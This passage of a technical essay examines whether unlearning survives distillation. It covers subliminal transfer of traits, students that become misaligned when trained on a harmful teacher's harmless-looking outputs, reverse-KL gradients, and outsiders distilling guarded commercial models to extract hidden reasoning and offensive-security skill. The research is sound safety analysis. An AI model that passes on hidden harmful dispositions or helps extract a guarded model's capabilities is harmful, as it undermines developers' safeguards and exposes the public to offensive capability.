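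The existing results don't settle the matter. The label experiment by Behrens and Zdeborová supports the team, since removing a class from the labels worked far better than removing it from the data. But they removed the class exactly, at every position, which no current unlearning method can do for a language model. In the TinyStories setting, where filtering had failed, applying unlearning to the teacher may have hidden the ability better, but the student still regained it easily under attack.

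A decisive experiment would train two fresh students on the same filtered text and change only the teacher, using the original model for one and the unlearned model for the other. Since the text contains nothing from the forget set, any difference in how fast the students relearn would have to come from the teachers' predictions on harmless text. Roger would be right about that unlearning method if the students relearned equally fast, but the team would be right if the unlearned model's student were slower.

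Two more models would make the result easier to interpret. A student distilled from the unlearned teacher on unfiltered text would show whether training on noise has a benefit of its own, and an oracle would show how much leakage remains. The experiment should include a task with separate contexts, such as Korean, and one with shared contexts, such as stories about trees. It should also use more than one unlearning method, because RMU may be a special case.

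The two sides also disagreed about which approach is easier to check. The team argued that dangerous capabilities can arise from combinations of harmless data, which a classifier would not flag. With unlearning, a developer can observe the model's behavior and keep adjusting the model before distilling it. Roger replied that current unlearning is too shallow for this to work. A model that refuses to help with a weapon in tests may still make informative predictions on the relevant pre-training text, so the developer would have to check those predictions directly. He thought that checking whether a classifier flags the same text would be about as informative.

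### From small networks to language models

By quantity alone, soft labels give a student language model more than enough information to recover its teacher's knowledge. The 2B Gemma 2 model trained on soft labels at 2 trillion positions, or about 1,000 for each of its weights. A linear student needs only one score per weight to recover its teacher. The comparison is loose, because nobody can find a deep network's weights by solving equations, and the GPT-2 students never fully recovered their teacher. Making the student smaller does not reliably prevent leakage. In some of Behrens and Zdeborová's experiments, when students only partly recovered the teacher, those with fewer hidden units than the teacher did best on the withheld examples.

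A more important difference is that the teachers in these experiments, and in those of Michel and colleagues, had not been through unlearning. They still had the withheld knowledge and showed it whenever someone tested them. The results are therefore good evidence against relying on filtered distillation text, at least when the contexts overlap, but only indirect evidence about unlearned teachers. A student that perfectly matches a well-unlearned teacher will learn the answers the teacher gives after unlearning. The danger is that the student will also match the teacher in contexts that the unlearning did not reach, where the teacher still predicts as it did before.

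Random facts may also be a poor model of dangerous knowledge. Biology is highly connected, so a fact about a pathogen can affect predictions in many harmless passages, and a student could combine several weak hints with what it already knows. But a slightly raised probability is far from enough for a usable skill. A student that gives Turin a probability of 0.02 has leaked the secret to anyone who knows what to ask, but a long laboratory procedure requires the right prediction at many steps. For such skills, the leak probably matters most because it lets fine-tuning start closer to the right answer. When fine-tuning begins, the cross-entropy for Turin is 3.9 in that student and 6.9 in one that never learned the secret.

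Tests that count only a teacher's top answers would miss a leak of this size. A developer could find it by comparing the teacher's probabilities with an oracle's on harmless text close to the forbidden subject. Nobody has an oracle for a full-sized model, but a smaller model trained on carefully filtered text might be good enough for this check.

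## Students that start from pretrained weights

A student that starts with random weights can get a capability only from its teacher. In most post-training distillation, as with the small Qwen3 models, the student has already been pretrained. Unlearning in the teacher therefore leaves two problems. The student may already have the capability that the developer removed from the teacher, and a student that shares its teacher's base model can pick up traits of the teacher that do not appear in the training text.

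### Knowledge the student already has

Suppose a company unlearns virology in a large model, then distils that model into a small student pretrained on the same web pages. How this affects the student's knowledge of virology depends on the distillation text. If the prompts are mathematics problems, the loss compares the two models only on mathematics and doesn't train the student to remove virology. Training on other subjects can accidentally damage existing knowledge, but developers choose settings that avoid this.

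If the prompts do cover virology, the student learns to copy the teacher's uninformative predictions. Its test scores will fall, but the knowledge probably stays in the weights, as Korean did in the copied model that Lee and colleagues trained to match an oracle.

Ordinary post-training may be enough to bring such knowledge back. In *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025), researchers unlearned a set of news articles and found that the model had become worse at answering questions in general. Fine-tuning it on a general collection of instructions and answers restored this ability, but it also restored the facts from the articles, even though the new data probably didn't contain them.

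That experiment did not involve a distilled student. Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether a student keeps hazardous knowledge from its own pretraining when it learns from an unlearned teacher. The results on output matching make it fairly safe to infer that the student would.

### New skills but few new facts

On-policy distillation is a common last step for pretrained students. In October 2026, Tang and Yang tested what this step can add. They separated knowledge of facts from the skill of combining them, which ordinary benchmarks measure together.

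Their facts were 25 tables of random digits. Each table assigns a digit to every pair of digits, and no rule connects its 100 entries, so a model can only memorise them. To apply table 3 to 1234 and 5678, the model looks up 1 with 5, then 2 with 6, and so on, and writes down the four resulting digits. The skill was to carry out seven such operations in the right order. In a chain, such as ((a∘b)∘c)∘d, each operation uses the result just before it. In a tree, such as (a∘b)∘(c∘d), the model must work out separate branches and keep their results until it combines them.

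Tang and Yang fine-tuned four models, from 0.6B to 7B parameters, on 20 of the tables and on chains. Each fine-tuned model was both the starting student and the base for its teachers. They trained one teacher on the other five tables and another to solve trees using the original 20. The control teacher was an unchanged copy of the student. All the main runs used reverse KL.

The skill transferred well. Students of the tree teacher solved 79.1 per cent of problems with tree shapes that neither they nor their teacher had trained on, compared with 0.7 per cent for students of the control. Students of the table teacher, however, answered only 13.1 per cent of single look-ups in the new tables, and 0.5 per cent of chains that used only those tables. Giving them 32 attempts at each look-up raised the score only to 15.7 per cent, so few of the missing facts could be recovered by repeated attempts.

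The direction of the KL divergence explains most of this. With ordinary KL, accuracy on the new tables rose from 11.0 to 54.1 per cent in Qwen3-4B and from 33.0 to 94.1 per cent in Gemma-2-2B, while the students were still writing the text. Switching to text written by the teacher barely changed accuracy on the facts any further.

The derivatives with respect to the student's score for token x show why. For ordinary KL, the derivative is q(x) − p(x), as before. For reverse KL it is

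q(x) · [ ln( q(x) / p(x) ) − KL(q‖p) ].

The student's own probability multiplies the whole expression. Suppose there are just two possible tokens and the teacher gives the correct one a probability of 0.99. The upward push on that token's score is then:

| Student's probability for the correct token | Push with ordinary KL | Push with reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.09 |
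| 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Reverse KL therefore corrects a student that already gives the correct token some probability, but does very little for one that puts nearly all its probability on a wrong token. In the bottom row, the loss is large, about 4.6, but its gradient barely changes the correct token's probability.

Tang and Yang also tested natural language. They trained a Qwen3-4B teacher on 809 questions about events of 2026, and it answered 84.6 per cent of them correctly. Its student scored 11.3 per cent before on-policy distillation and 9.6 per cent afterwards. A mathematics teacher raised its student's score on 201 competition problems from 17.4 to 23.9 per cent, a gain of 13 problems. But the events teacher's student also gained four problems on the same test, so the evidence that skills transfer is much weaker in natural language than with the tables.

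### Removed facts and removed skills

The teachers in these experiments had gained facts or skills, and none had gone through unlearning, so any conclusion about removed capabilities is an inference from these results.

Reverse KL offers some protection against a student picking up facts it never learned. In the earlier example of the secret data centre, a badly unlearned teacher still gave "Turin" a probability of 0.02. If the student gives Turin the same low probability as any other city, reverse KL trains it only weakly towards that answer. But this protection depends on the loss function, which developers have reasons to change. On Qwen3-4B, ToDi, a hybrid of forward and reverse KL, did better than either on both tests, scoring 64.3 per cent on the new tables and 86.4 per cent on unseen trees. A developer who adopted it to improve reasoning would also make it easier for the student to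 pick up facts left in the teacher.

Reverse KL can suppress facts that the student already has, but it does not remove them. It strongly penalizes tokens to which the student gives a high probability and the teacher a low one, so it could make a hazardous answer less likely if the prompts brought one up.

Skills are the greater concern. Tang and Yang's students solved new trees by applying a newly learned skill to facts they already knew. A developer might remove dangerous facts from a teacher but leave its general ability to plan long procedures, because many harmless tasks need it. Distillation could then teach that planning to a student that still has the facts from its own pretraining. The student might then be able to do something that neither model could do before. A multiple-choice test such as WMDP might miss the change, because the student would have learned no new facts. Laboratory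 work is very different from tasks with random digits, so this is only a possibility to test for.

Partially removing a skill may also be less effective than it seems. The tree skill carried over to shapes absent from the distillation prompts, so if an unlearned teacher still shows a skill on some problems, the student could learn a more general form of it.

### Traits that the data do not show

The other problem, subliminal learning, arises even when the student starts without the unwanted trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues described and named it in 2025, and their article appeared in *Nature* in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

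In their best-known experiment, the researchers gave the teacher an instruction saying that it loved owls, then had it continue short lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the rest, without the instruction. The copy named owls more often when asked for its favourite animal. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, repeated the experiment with 30,000 lists per animal, keeping only lists of positive integers below 1,000 with a consistent separator. After this training, Llama-3.1-8B named the teacher's animal in almost every answer.

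Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem, which *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises. If both models start from the same weights, one small enough step of gradient descent on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher in weight space, regardless of the text's content.

A model with two weights, a and b, illustrates the effect. Its public output is a + b and its trait output is 3a + b. Fine-tuning for the trait raises the teacher's a by 0.3 and its b by 0.1, so the trait output rises by 1.0 and the public output by 0.4. The student starts from the same weights and trains only to match the teacher's public output. Both weights affect that output equally, so training raises each by 0.2. This raises the student's trait output by 3·0.2 + 0.2, or 0.8, without any training on the trait. In a student from a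 different base model, the trait output might be −3a + b, and the same training would lower it by 0.4.

Let δ be the teacher's small change in weights and J the matrix that describes how the public outputs respond to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. One gradient step on the squared difference, at learning rate η, changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ. The dot product of that step with the teacher's change is η‖Jδ‖², which cannot be negative. The argument depends on both models having the same J, which is why they must start from the same weights.

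It covers only the student's first step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) and *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) point out that it does not guarantee that later steps, which start from different weights, keep the same direction.

The effect does not require pretraining. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses a small classifier with extra outputs unrelated to its task. A student trained to match only these outputs can still gain some of the teacher's ability to classify, provided both networks started from the same random weights. The transfer is weaker when the extra outputs are few relative to the width of the layer that feeds them. A developer who trains a fresh student of the teacher's architecture should therefore draw new random weights instead of reusing the teacher's initial ones.

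The early evidence agreed with the theorem. Cloud and colleagues found that a love of owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found the same with letter counting in *Beyond Owls*. They trained a Qwen3.6 teacher to count letters, then fine-tuned a student from Nvidia's Nemotron family on its answers to unrelated questions. The student counted 9.5 per cent of test items correctly, against 9.3 per cent for a student whose Qwen3.6 teacher had not been trained to count letters. The same Nemotron model could learn the task, since training it directly on letter counting raised its score to 80.9 per cent.

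Hadley and Gultepe go further and consider shared initial weights a requirement. On their account, the link between owls and particular numbers is an accident of the network's weights, so only a student with the same accidents can link the numbers back to owls. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. The shift in preference grew by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama. This is good evidence that accidental structure can carry a trait. But their teachers and students always had the same weights, so the experiment could not rule out other ways of carrying one.

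### Transfer between separately trained models

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested the requirement directly on small open models that exist in several versions. (The first author, Angela Tang, had no part in the experiments with digit tables.) Some pairs of Pythia models share their initial weights but were pretrained on the data in different orders, some share the order but not the initial weights, and some share neither. The OLMo models also differ in their pretraining corpus.

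In the hard-label experiments, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher to favour an animal and trained students on its number lists, using many combinations of settings. Control students trained on numbers from the unmodified model. They measured the probability that each student gave to the animal's name on prompts about preferences, counted the students that exceeded the highest control value, and then looked at the size of the effect in those students.

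| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different initial weights and corpus | 37% | 2.5 |
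| Pythia and OLMo, in either direction | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row has far more successes than chance would produce, so shared initial weights are not necessary, but they still matter a great deal. The fall in the median from 35.3 points to 0.8 understates the difference, because the medians exclude runs that failed to beat the controls, which were 81 per cent of the runs in the "both different" row. A few unrelated pairs showed large effects, up to 61 points. Many of the strongest cross-model results in Pythia came after long training that had also damaged the student's general language ability, damage that a developer would probably notice.

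With soft labels, the advantage of a shared model largely disappeared. Tang and colleagues used on-policy distillation on passages of ordinary text, with reverse KL over the full vocabulary, and removed any text that mentioned the animal. In the comparison of initial weights, data order and corpus, every student had a stronger preference for the animal than its control, and students from the teacher's own base model did not consistently show a stronger preference than the others. A preference for bears also passed between different models in 26 of 30 larger-scale pairs, including pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. A few hundred distinct passages, each used several times, produced about 90 per cent of the effect of 20,000 passages.

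Much of this is the leak from the previous section in another form. A teacher that favoured bears put bear-related words among its ten most likely tokens more than a hundred times as often as the original model did. When Tang and colleagues excluded 43 tokens for animal names from the loss, transfer within the same model dropped sharply but did not stop, while transfer from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M almost disappeared. The part that passes easily between unrelated models therefore seems to be mostly visible in the soft labels to anyone who knows which tokens to inspect.

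The theorem is compatible with all of this, because it gives a condition under which transfer must begin but does not rule out other routes. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) still describes a shared base model as the condition for the effect, and that remains a good rule of thumb for number lists and hard labels.

### How fragile the effect is

Several groups have found subliminal learning hard to produce. According to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), demonstrations usually take tens of thousands of examples. Egan and colleagues, citing earlier work that includes *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), report that a trait can vanish when the system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation) differs between training and testing. The student may also learn the wrong trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao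 and Zhong (2026) measured which of 30 related answers gained the most in each student. In 75.3 per cent of cases, it was an answer other than the teacher's. For example, a teacher that favoured emerald made its student favour green.

Studies disagree about whether transfer depends on the training method. Most experiments use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reported no transfer in three models when all the weights were trained, and none when plain gradient descent replaced an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each weight. Tang and colleagues did get transfer in Pythia-160M when they trained all the weights with plain gradient descent, but at a much higher learning rate. Their result shows that transfer can occur without LoRA, but not that it is common when all the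 weights are trained at normal settings.

Most of these failures come from number lists and hard labels, which carry little information about the teacher. The failures are less reassuring for developers who distil with soft labels, because Tang and colleagues found that transfer was then more consistent and took less training.

### Misalignment through on-policy distillation

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) studied a disposition that matters more for safety than a harmless preference for animals. They fine-tuned a chat model to give harmful answers on one narrow kind of task, such as medical advice, and used it as a teacher. The student was the original, well-behaved model. Another model judged how many answers were coherent but harmful.

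Before distillation, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 6.7 per cent of test prompts, while the teachers did so for 83.3 per cent on average. Students then trained on 1,200 harmless prompts from many fields. Training on hard labels, filtered to remove harmful text, raised the student's rate of harmful answers to 57.6 per cent. Training on soft labels for the same kind of text raised it to 71.5 per cent. On-policy distillation raised it to 67.2 per cent, although the teacher supplied only a probability for each token the students had written.

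Askin and colleagues ran an experiment with Qwen3-14B to test whether misalignment arose because the students occasionally wrote something harmful and the teacher's high probabilities reinforced it. They deleted harmful answers before each update, keeping 80 to 85 per cent of the samples, and the misalignment rate stayed the same.

Some of this transfer is hard to call subliminal. Many of the harmless prompts asked for advice or tutoring, and a teacher that gives bad advice will favour slightly worse words throughout an answer, even when no single answer is harmful enough for the filter. Mathematics problems are a cleaner test. On-policy distillation with 7,500 of them per epoch raised the rate to only 24.5 per cent, which is well above 6.7 per cent but far below the result with general prompts. Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher determines which kinds of misbehaviour the student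 picks up, and the data determine how much.

Conversely, distilling a well-behaved teacher into misaligned students lowered their rate of harmful answers to near its original level. The experiment did not test how quickly a little fine-tuning would bring the harmful behaviour back, so the behaviour may only be suppressed, like the knowledge in unlearned models.

Developers often do not know which trait to look for, and Egan and colleagues propose a method for this case. The teacher generates several datasets on different subjects, and each one is used to fine-tune a separate copy of the base model. A trait should change the weights by a similar amount in every copy, while the skills involved vary with the subject. The method therefore divides the average change along each direction by its variance across the copies. Suppose a trait direction changes by 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 in three copies, and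 a skill direction by 2, 8 and 5. The skill has the larger average, but the ratio is 150 for the trait and 0.8 for the skill. So far the method has recovered preferences for animals in Qwen2.5-7B. It always returns some direction, whether or not a trait exists, and it would not distinguish a hidden capability used in only some subjects from any other skill.

### The missing test of a removed capability

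Nearly all of these experiments transfer preferences or dispositions, which a model can show by slightly changing its choice of words. A capability such as designing a virus needs far more information. Dubiński and colleagues come closest to testing one. They built a random neural network with 420 parameters that turns four numbers into four others, and trained a Qwen3.6 model on 50,000 examples to predict its outputs. The teacher's predictions explained 92 per cent of the variance in the correct answers. The teacher then continued lists of words and answered general questions, and the researchers removed all digits and every word connected with the task from this text.

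A student from the same base model was trained on this text with soft labels limited to the teacher's 32 most likely tokens. It explained 38 per cent of the variance, compared with 27 per cent for the best linear formula, so it had learned something about the network beyond a linear trend. A student trained with hard labels explained none of the variance. Two other random networks gave similar but weaker results.

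Skills transferred more easily when the student already partly had them. Qwen3.6 counted letters correctly 27.3 per cent of the time, and a specially trained teacher 95.2 per cent. Training Qwen3.6 on 11,000 of the teacher's answers to unrelated questions, as hard labels, raised its accuracy to 59.8 per cent. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that subliminal learning may amplify what a model can already do. If so, a student that has partial knowledge of a dangerous subject from pretraining could become more capable in it by training on harmless text from a teacher that is strong in that subject.

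In both experiments, the teacher showed the skill whenever someone asked for it. No published study of subliminal learning seems to have used a teacher that had gone through unlearning, and the theorem allows two quite different outcomes.

If the common base model already had the capability and the developer unlearned it only in the teacher, the student starts with the capability and moves towards the teacher's unlearned weights. Some of the suppression might then spread to the student, even through text on other subjects. But if the teacher learned the capability after it split from the base model, as a specialist in cybersecurity might, a shallow unlearning leaves most of what it learned in its weights. A student that starts from the base model and moves towards those weights could gain part of a latent capability that neither model shows in its answers. A student that starts from its own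 random weights would not gain the capability this way.

The random-network task would be a good test of the second case, because no base model can have learned it in pretraining. One would train a teacher on the task, make it unlearn the task until its predictions were no better than chance, and then distil it on unrelated text into a copy of the base model. A control student would learn from a teacher that had never trained on the task. If the first student then learned to predict the network from fewer examples than the control, the hidden capability would have passed from teacher to student without appearing in the outputs of either.

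## When outsiders distil a guarded model

In the cases so far, one developer controlled both models and had tried to remove a capability from the teacher. Outsiders can also distil a commercial model by buying access to it and training their own student on its answers. The commercial model usually still has its dangerous capabilities, and its developer relies on refusals and filters to stop users from accessing them.

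AI companies use the term "adversarial distillation" for distillation they have not authorised. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines it as the systematic use of one model's outputs or reasoning, without permission, to train or improve another. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), limits the term to copying that serves a foreign adversary or companies under its jurisdiction.

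### Why the guards stay behind

A guard decides which requests get an answer. It may be part of the model, which has learned to refuse, or a separate program that checks requests and answers. Write g(x) = 1 if the guards block prompt x and g(x) = 0 if they let it through, and let p(y|x) be the probability that the model would give answer y without any guards. The service then returns

- a refusal, if g(x) = 1;
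- an answer drawn from p(y|x), if g(x) = 0.

The answers an outsider receives from a guarded model are much the same as those of an unguarded one, although training a model to refuse also changes its other answers a little. If the outsider sends 100,000 programming questions and the guards block 2,000 of them, the outsider still gets 98,000 ordinary answers, and nothing in them teaches a student to refuse. A separate filter is even less likely to carry over to the student, because it runs on the company's servers and is not part of the model.

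The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, published a brief called *Adversarial Distillation* in February 2026. According to the brief, distilled models can keep strong coding abilities while picking up little or none of their teachers' safety training.

*What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) reports a similar separation in a test of political censorship. Their company, CTGT, offers distilled models, so it has an interest in the result. On 76 pairs of questions, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash was 45 points more censored on topics sensitive in China than on matched controls. American models trained on its outputs got better at financial reasoning, but their censorship stayed at the level of the base model. The training text was about finance, which probably triggered little censorship in the teacher, so this is a weak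 test of whether censorship can spread. But it fairly represents what outsiders do, because they also choose which subjects to train on.

The misaligned teachers in Askin and colleagues' experiments passed on a disposition through harmless text to students built on the same base model. An outsider normally starts from a different base model and receives only hard labels, and hidden traits transfer much less reliably under those conditions.

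### Offensive skill from defensive work

Many current models write out their intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI shows its customers only a summary. The full text can contain information that the answer leaves out, which makes it valuable training material. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes an internal study of how much difference the hidden text makes.

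The teacher was a model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026, and it worked on programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI trained one copy of a pretrained student on what a customer would see of this work, including the summaries, and another copy on the exact reasoning. Both copies then went through a light round of RL that rewarded correct answers.

OpenAI tested the students on two security benchmarks. One, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as browser components. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, took the scores below from OpenAI's charts. The budget is how much output, in weighted tokens, a student could use for reasoning.

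| Stage and budget | Benchmark | Student trained on summaries | Student trained on exact reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only, largest budget | ExploitBench | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| Fine-tuning only, largest budget | SEC-bench Pro | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| After RL, about 520,000 tokens (the largest budget) | ExploitBench | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| After RL, about 520,000 tokens (the largest budget) | SEC-bench Pro | 30.6% | 38.4% |
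| After RL, about 16,000 tokens | ExploitBench | 18.0% | 13.6% |

The student trained on exact reasoning led on both tests at the largest token budget, before and after RL. After RL, it fell behind when the budget was small. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, a Spanish account of the study, agrees and adds that after RL the exact reasoning helped only at the largest budget tested. Perhaps this student had learned to reason at length and ran out of tokens before it reached an answer. An attacker can usually choose the budget, so the scores at the largest one matter most for security, although reaching them takes more tokens per attempt.

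OpenAI concludes that protecting the exact reasoning can limit the transfer of offensive capability. The figures support a modest version of this claim. After RL, the student trained on summaries reached 73 per cent of the score of the student trained on the exact reasoning on ExploitBench, and 80 per cent on SEC-bench Pro. Hiding the reasoning therefore reduced what the student gained, but a little further training raised its scores above those the other student had before RL.

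The study does not isolate how much the teacher contributed overall. On SEC-bench Pro, RL raised the score of the student trained on summaries from 1.5 to 30.6 per cent. The teacher's visible work may have prepared the student for that gain, or RL may have been able to produce much of it anyway. Training a third copy of the student with RL but without the teacher's outputs would help to distinguish these explanations.

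Independent work gives another reason to be cautious about hiding reasoning as a defence. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) reports that some defences that look effective right after distillation fail after later reinforcement learning. It also reports that data already available from commercial services can improve a student's reasoning as much as the full hidden text.

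For the question of removed capabilities, the teacher's tasks matter more than the gap between the students. The teacher did permitted work, and the benchmarks measured skills useful for attacks. If OpenAI is right that the exact reasoning accounts for the higher scores, a student can learn an offensive skill from a teacher that never did anything its guards would forbid. This is consistent with Tang and Yang's finding that students apply a newly learned skill to problems outside their training data. But the evidence comes from only one teacher and one student, in a study by a company with a commercial interest in keeping its models' reasoning secret. OpenAI is still testing other students and training procedures.

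### How much copying takes place

Most figures on the scale of distillation by outsiders come from the companies whose models they copy. According to CNAS, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that these exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, or roughly 9,000 to 25,000 per exchange.

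CNAS compares this with the fine-tuning data for DeepSeek-R1, which the research group Epoch AI put at 6.4 billion tokens, and argues that each company's share would be orders of magnitude larger. On these numbers, an equal share would be about 8 to 21 times as large, which is still a lot of data but closer to one order of magnitude than to several.

OpenAI traced one campaign against its models to the first week of July 2026. 日本時事新聞 reports that on two days late that month, more than 4,000 users made 16,000 requests in an attempt to obtain protected reasoning. OpenAI attributed a core part of the campaign to people linked to Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence for this. By November, OpenAI was taking action against thousands to tens of thousands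 of accounts in a week. These numbers measure the activity OpenAI detected, not how much usable data anyone obtained.

Much of the copying has been quite open. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with another OpenAI model and making 10,750 training examples for Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the approach is attractive because a Chinese team pays for the answer to a difficult question once and can then reuse it in training.

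In September 2026, US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Chinese government has defended the technique more than it has denied the accusation. According to a US official, Chinese officials at a meeting in July called distillation a standard way to develop AI and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no specific commitments.

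Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. The same official said Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

CNAS takes the developers' persistence as evidence that distillation works, since persisting would otherwise be a serious strategic error. But it acknowledges that nobody can measure the gain directly. That would mean training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, and outsiders have neither the model nor the data. Test results don't settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than in abstract puzzles, perhaps because those skills are easier to distil or because Chinese developers concentrate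 on skills that sell.

The American companies have a commercial interest in stopping outsiders from distilling their models. OpenAI supports tighter export controls on chips and a law that would help the US government identify and sanction foreign copiers. Its revised terms of November 2026 forbid customers from using its models or their outputs to build replacements for those models. That rule protects the company's business whether or not the replacement would be dangerous. The safety argument may still be right, but the companies would have reason to make it even if the danger were small.

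### Whether better guards would stop it

Both companies report that new safeguards have made protected reasoning much harder to obtain. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that, by Anthropic's figures of 12 October 2026, distillers now get 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before. Anthropic said the system wrongly blocks legitimate requests less than 0.1 per cent of the time. It also banned tens of thousands of accounts and said the Chinese company Z.ai had tried to distil Claude while developing its GLM-5.3 model. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters.

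OpenAI tested its own safeguards with six attacking models that adapted to the target's responses. Attempts to obtain reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent. Both the model and the safeguards changed between the two tests, so the improvement cannot be credited to the safeguards alone. OpenAI did not publish a rate of wrongly blocked requests.

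These measures also burden honest customers. Some developers have to rebuild their applications or accept slower and more expensive answers, and Anthropic charges for requests it blocks.

The effect of a 90 to 99 per cent cut depends on how much data an outsider needs. An outsider who had been getting 10 billion reasoning tokens would still get between 100 million and 1 billion. The cut also applies only to hidden reasoning. Customers must still receive answers, and OpenAI's study suggests that training a student on visible content, followed by RL, can give it much of the guarded model's capability.

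*Countering Model Distillation* (2026), from the American policy institute RAND, argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to deter copying. They can raise its cost or lower the quality of the resulting model, but distillation would remain attractive, so governments might need broader policy tools. The incentive is clear in China, where export controls make computing power scarce and distillation saves some of it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that sanctions would be "on the table" for covert copying that amounts to intellectual-property theft.

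Enforcement also has gaps where cloud companies sell access to the leading models. CNAS notes that these companies' privacy promises can prevent a model's developer from seeing what customers do on their platforms. The cloud companies have less reason to look closely, because they can profit from any popular model, including those of the accused Chinese developers.

### What unlearning the served model would change

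A developer could respond by applying unlearning to the model it serves to customers. Whether this would help depends on how thorough the unlearning is.

| State of the capability | Response to a dangerous request | What permitted answers can teach a student |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded | A refusal, unless the guards fail | Any part of the capability that the work uses |
| Suppressed | An uninformative answer | Whatever the unlearning left visible in other contexts |
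| Removed | An uninformative answer | Nothing that depends on the capability |

Unlearning helps most clearly when guards fail. Suppose an outsider sends 100,000 dangerous requests and the guards miss one in a thousand. A guarded model would supply 100 useful answers for the student's training data, while a thoroughly unlearned one would supply none. Even suppression could help, because outsiders who see only a model's answers cannot fine-tune its weights to restore the capability.

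Outsiders also get less from a badly unlearned model than the developer's student would, because they see only its text and not its soft labels. In the data-centre example, they would see "Turin" about once in 50 answers and then have to tell it apart from the model's ordinary mistakes.

Permitted answers are a harder problem. Unlearning reduces what an outsider gains from training on them only if it changes them, and the retain term in the standard methods is there to prevent such changes. If the retain set includes defensive security work, a successful run leaves the model's answers on that work almost unchanged, so a student trained on them would learn almost as much as it would have before unlearning.

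The trade-off is therefore mild for some capabilities and severe for others. Few customers need the properties of a particular pathogen, so a developer could remove such facts without making the product much worse. The gain would also be limited, since harmless answers rarely contain these facts and an outsider's student may know some of them from its own pretraining. But customers rely on the model's ability to find weaknesses in software every time they ask it to check their code. To stop a student from learning that skill, the developer would have to make those answers worse for customers too.

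An extension of OpenAI's study could measure this. Researchers would distil a guarded teacher and an unlearned version of it into copies of the same student, using the same permitted tasks, and then train both students with the same RL. If the unlearned teacher's student scored lower on attacks, they would compare the two teachers on defensive work to measure how much defensive ability the unlearning had removed.

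OpenAI has chosen to keep the capability and, according to SC Media, to curb misuse through training, monitoring and red teaming (hiring or building attackers to find weaknesses) instead of restricting what its models know. Its *Strengthening cyber resilience* explains that defensive and offensive work often rest on the same foundations, and that the company wants to give an advantage to defenders, who tend to be outnumbered and short of resources.

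The public has good reason to favour this choice, since a model that could not recognise a vulnerability would be little help in fixing one. Developers also have a commercial incentive to make it, because one that removed the skill would lose sales to competitors, while most of the benefit of weaker copies would go to other people. Outsiders could also turn to a competitor's model that still had the skill. Protecting the reasoning, by contrast, both serves the public and preserves the developer's lead.

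Li and colleagues propose giving vetted users the original model and everyone else an unlearned one, which would avoid part of this conflict. Outsiders would have to pass the vetting before they could copy the full skill, but every small company would also have to pass it to get its code checked. Ordinary registration would not be strict enough, since CNAS describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

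## Putting unlearning before distillation in a release pipeline

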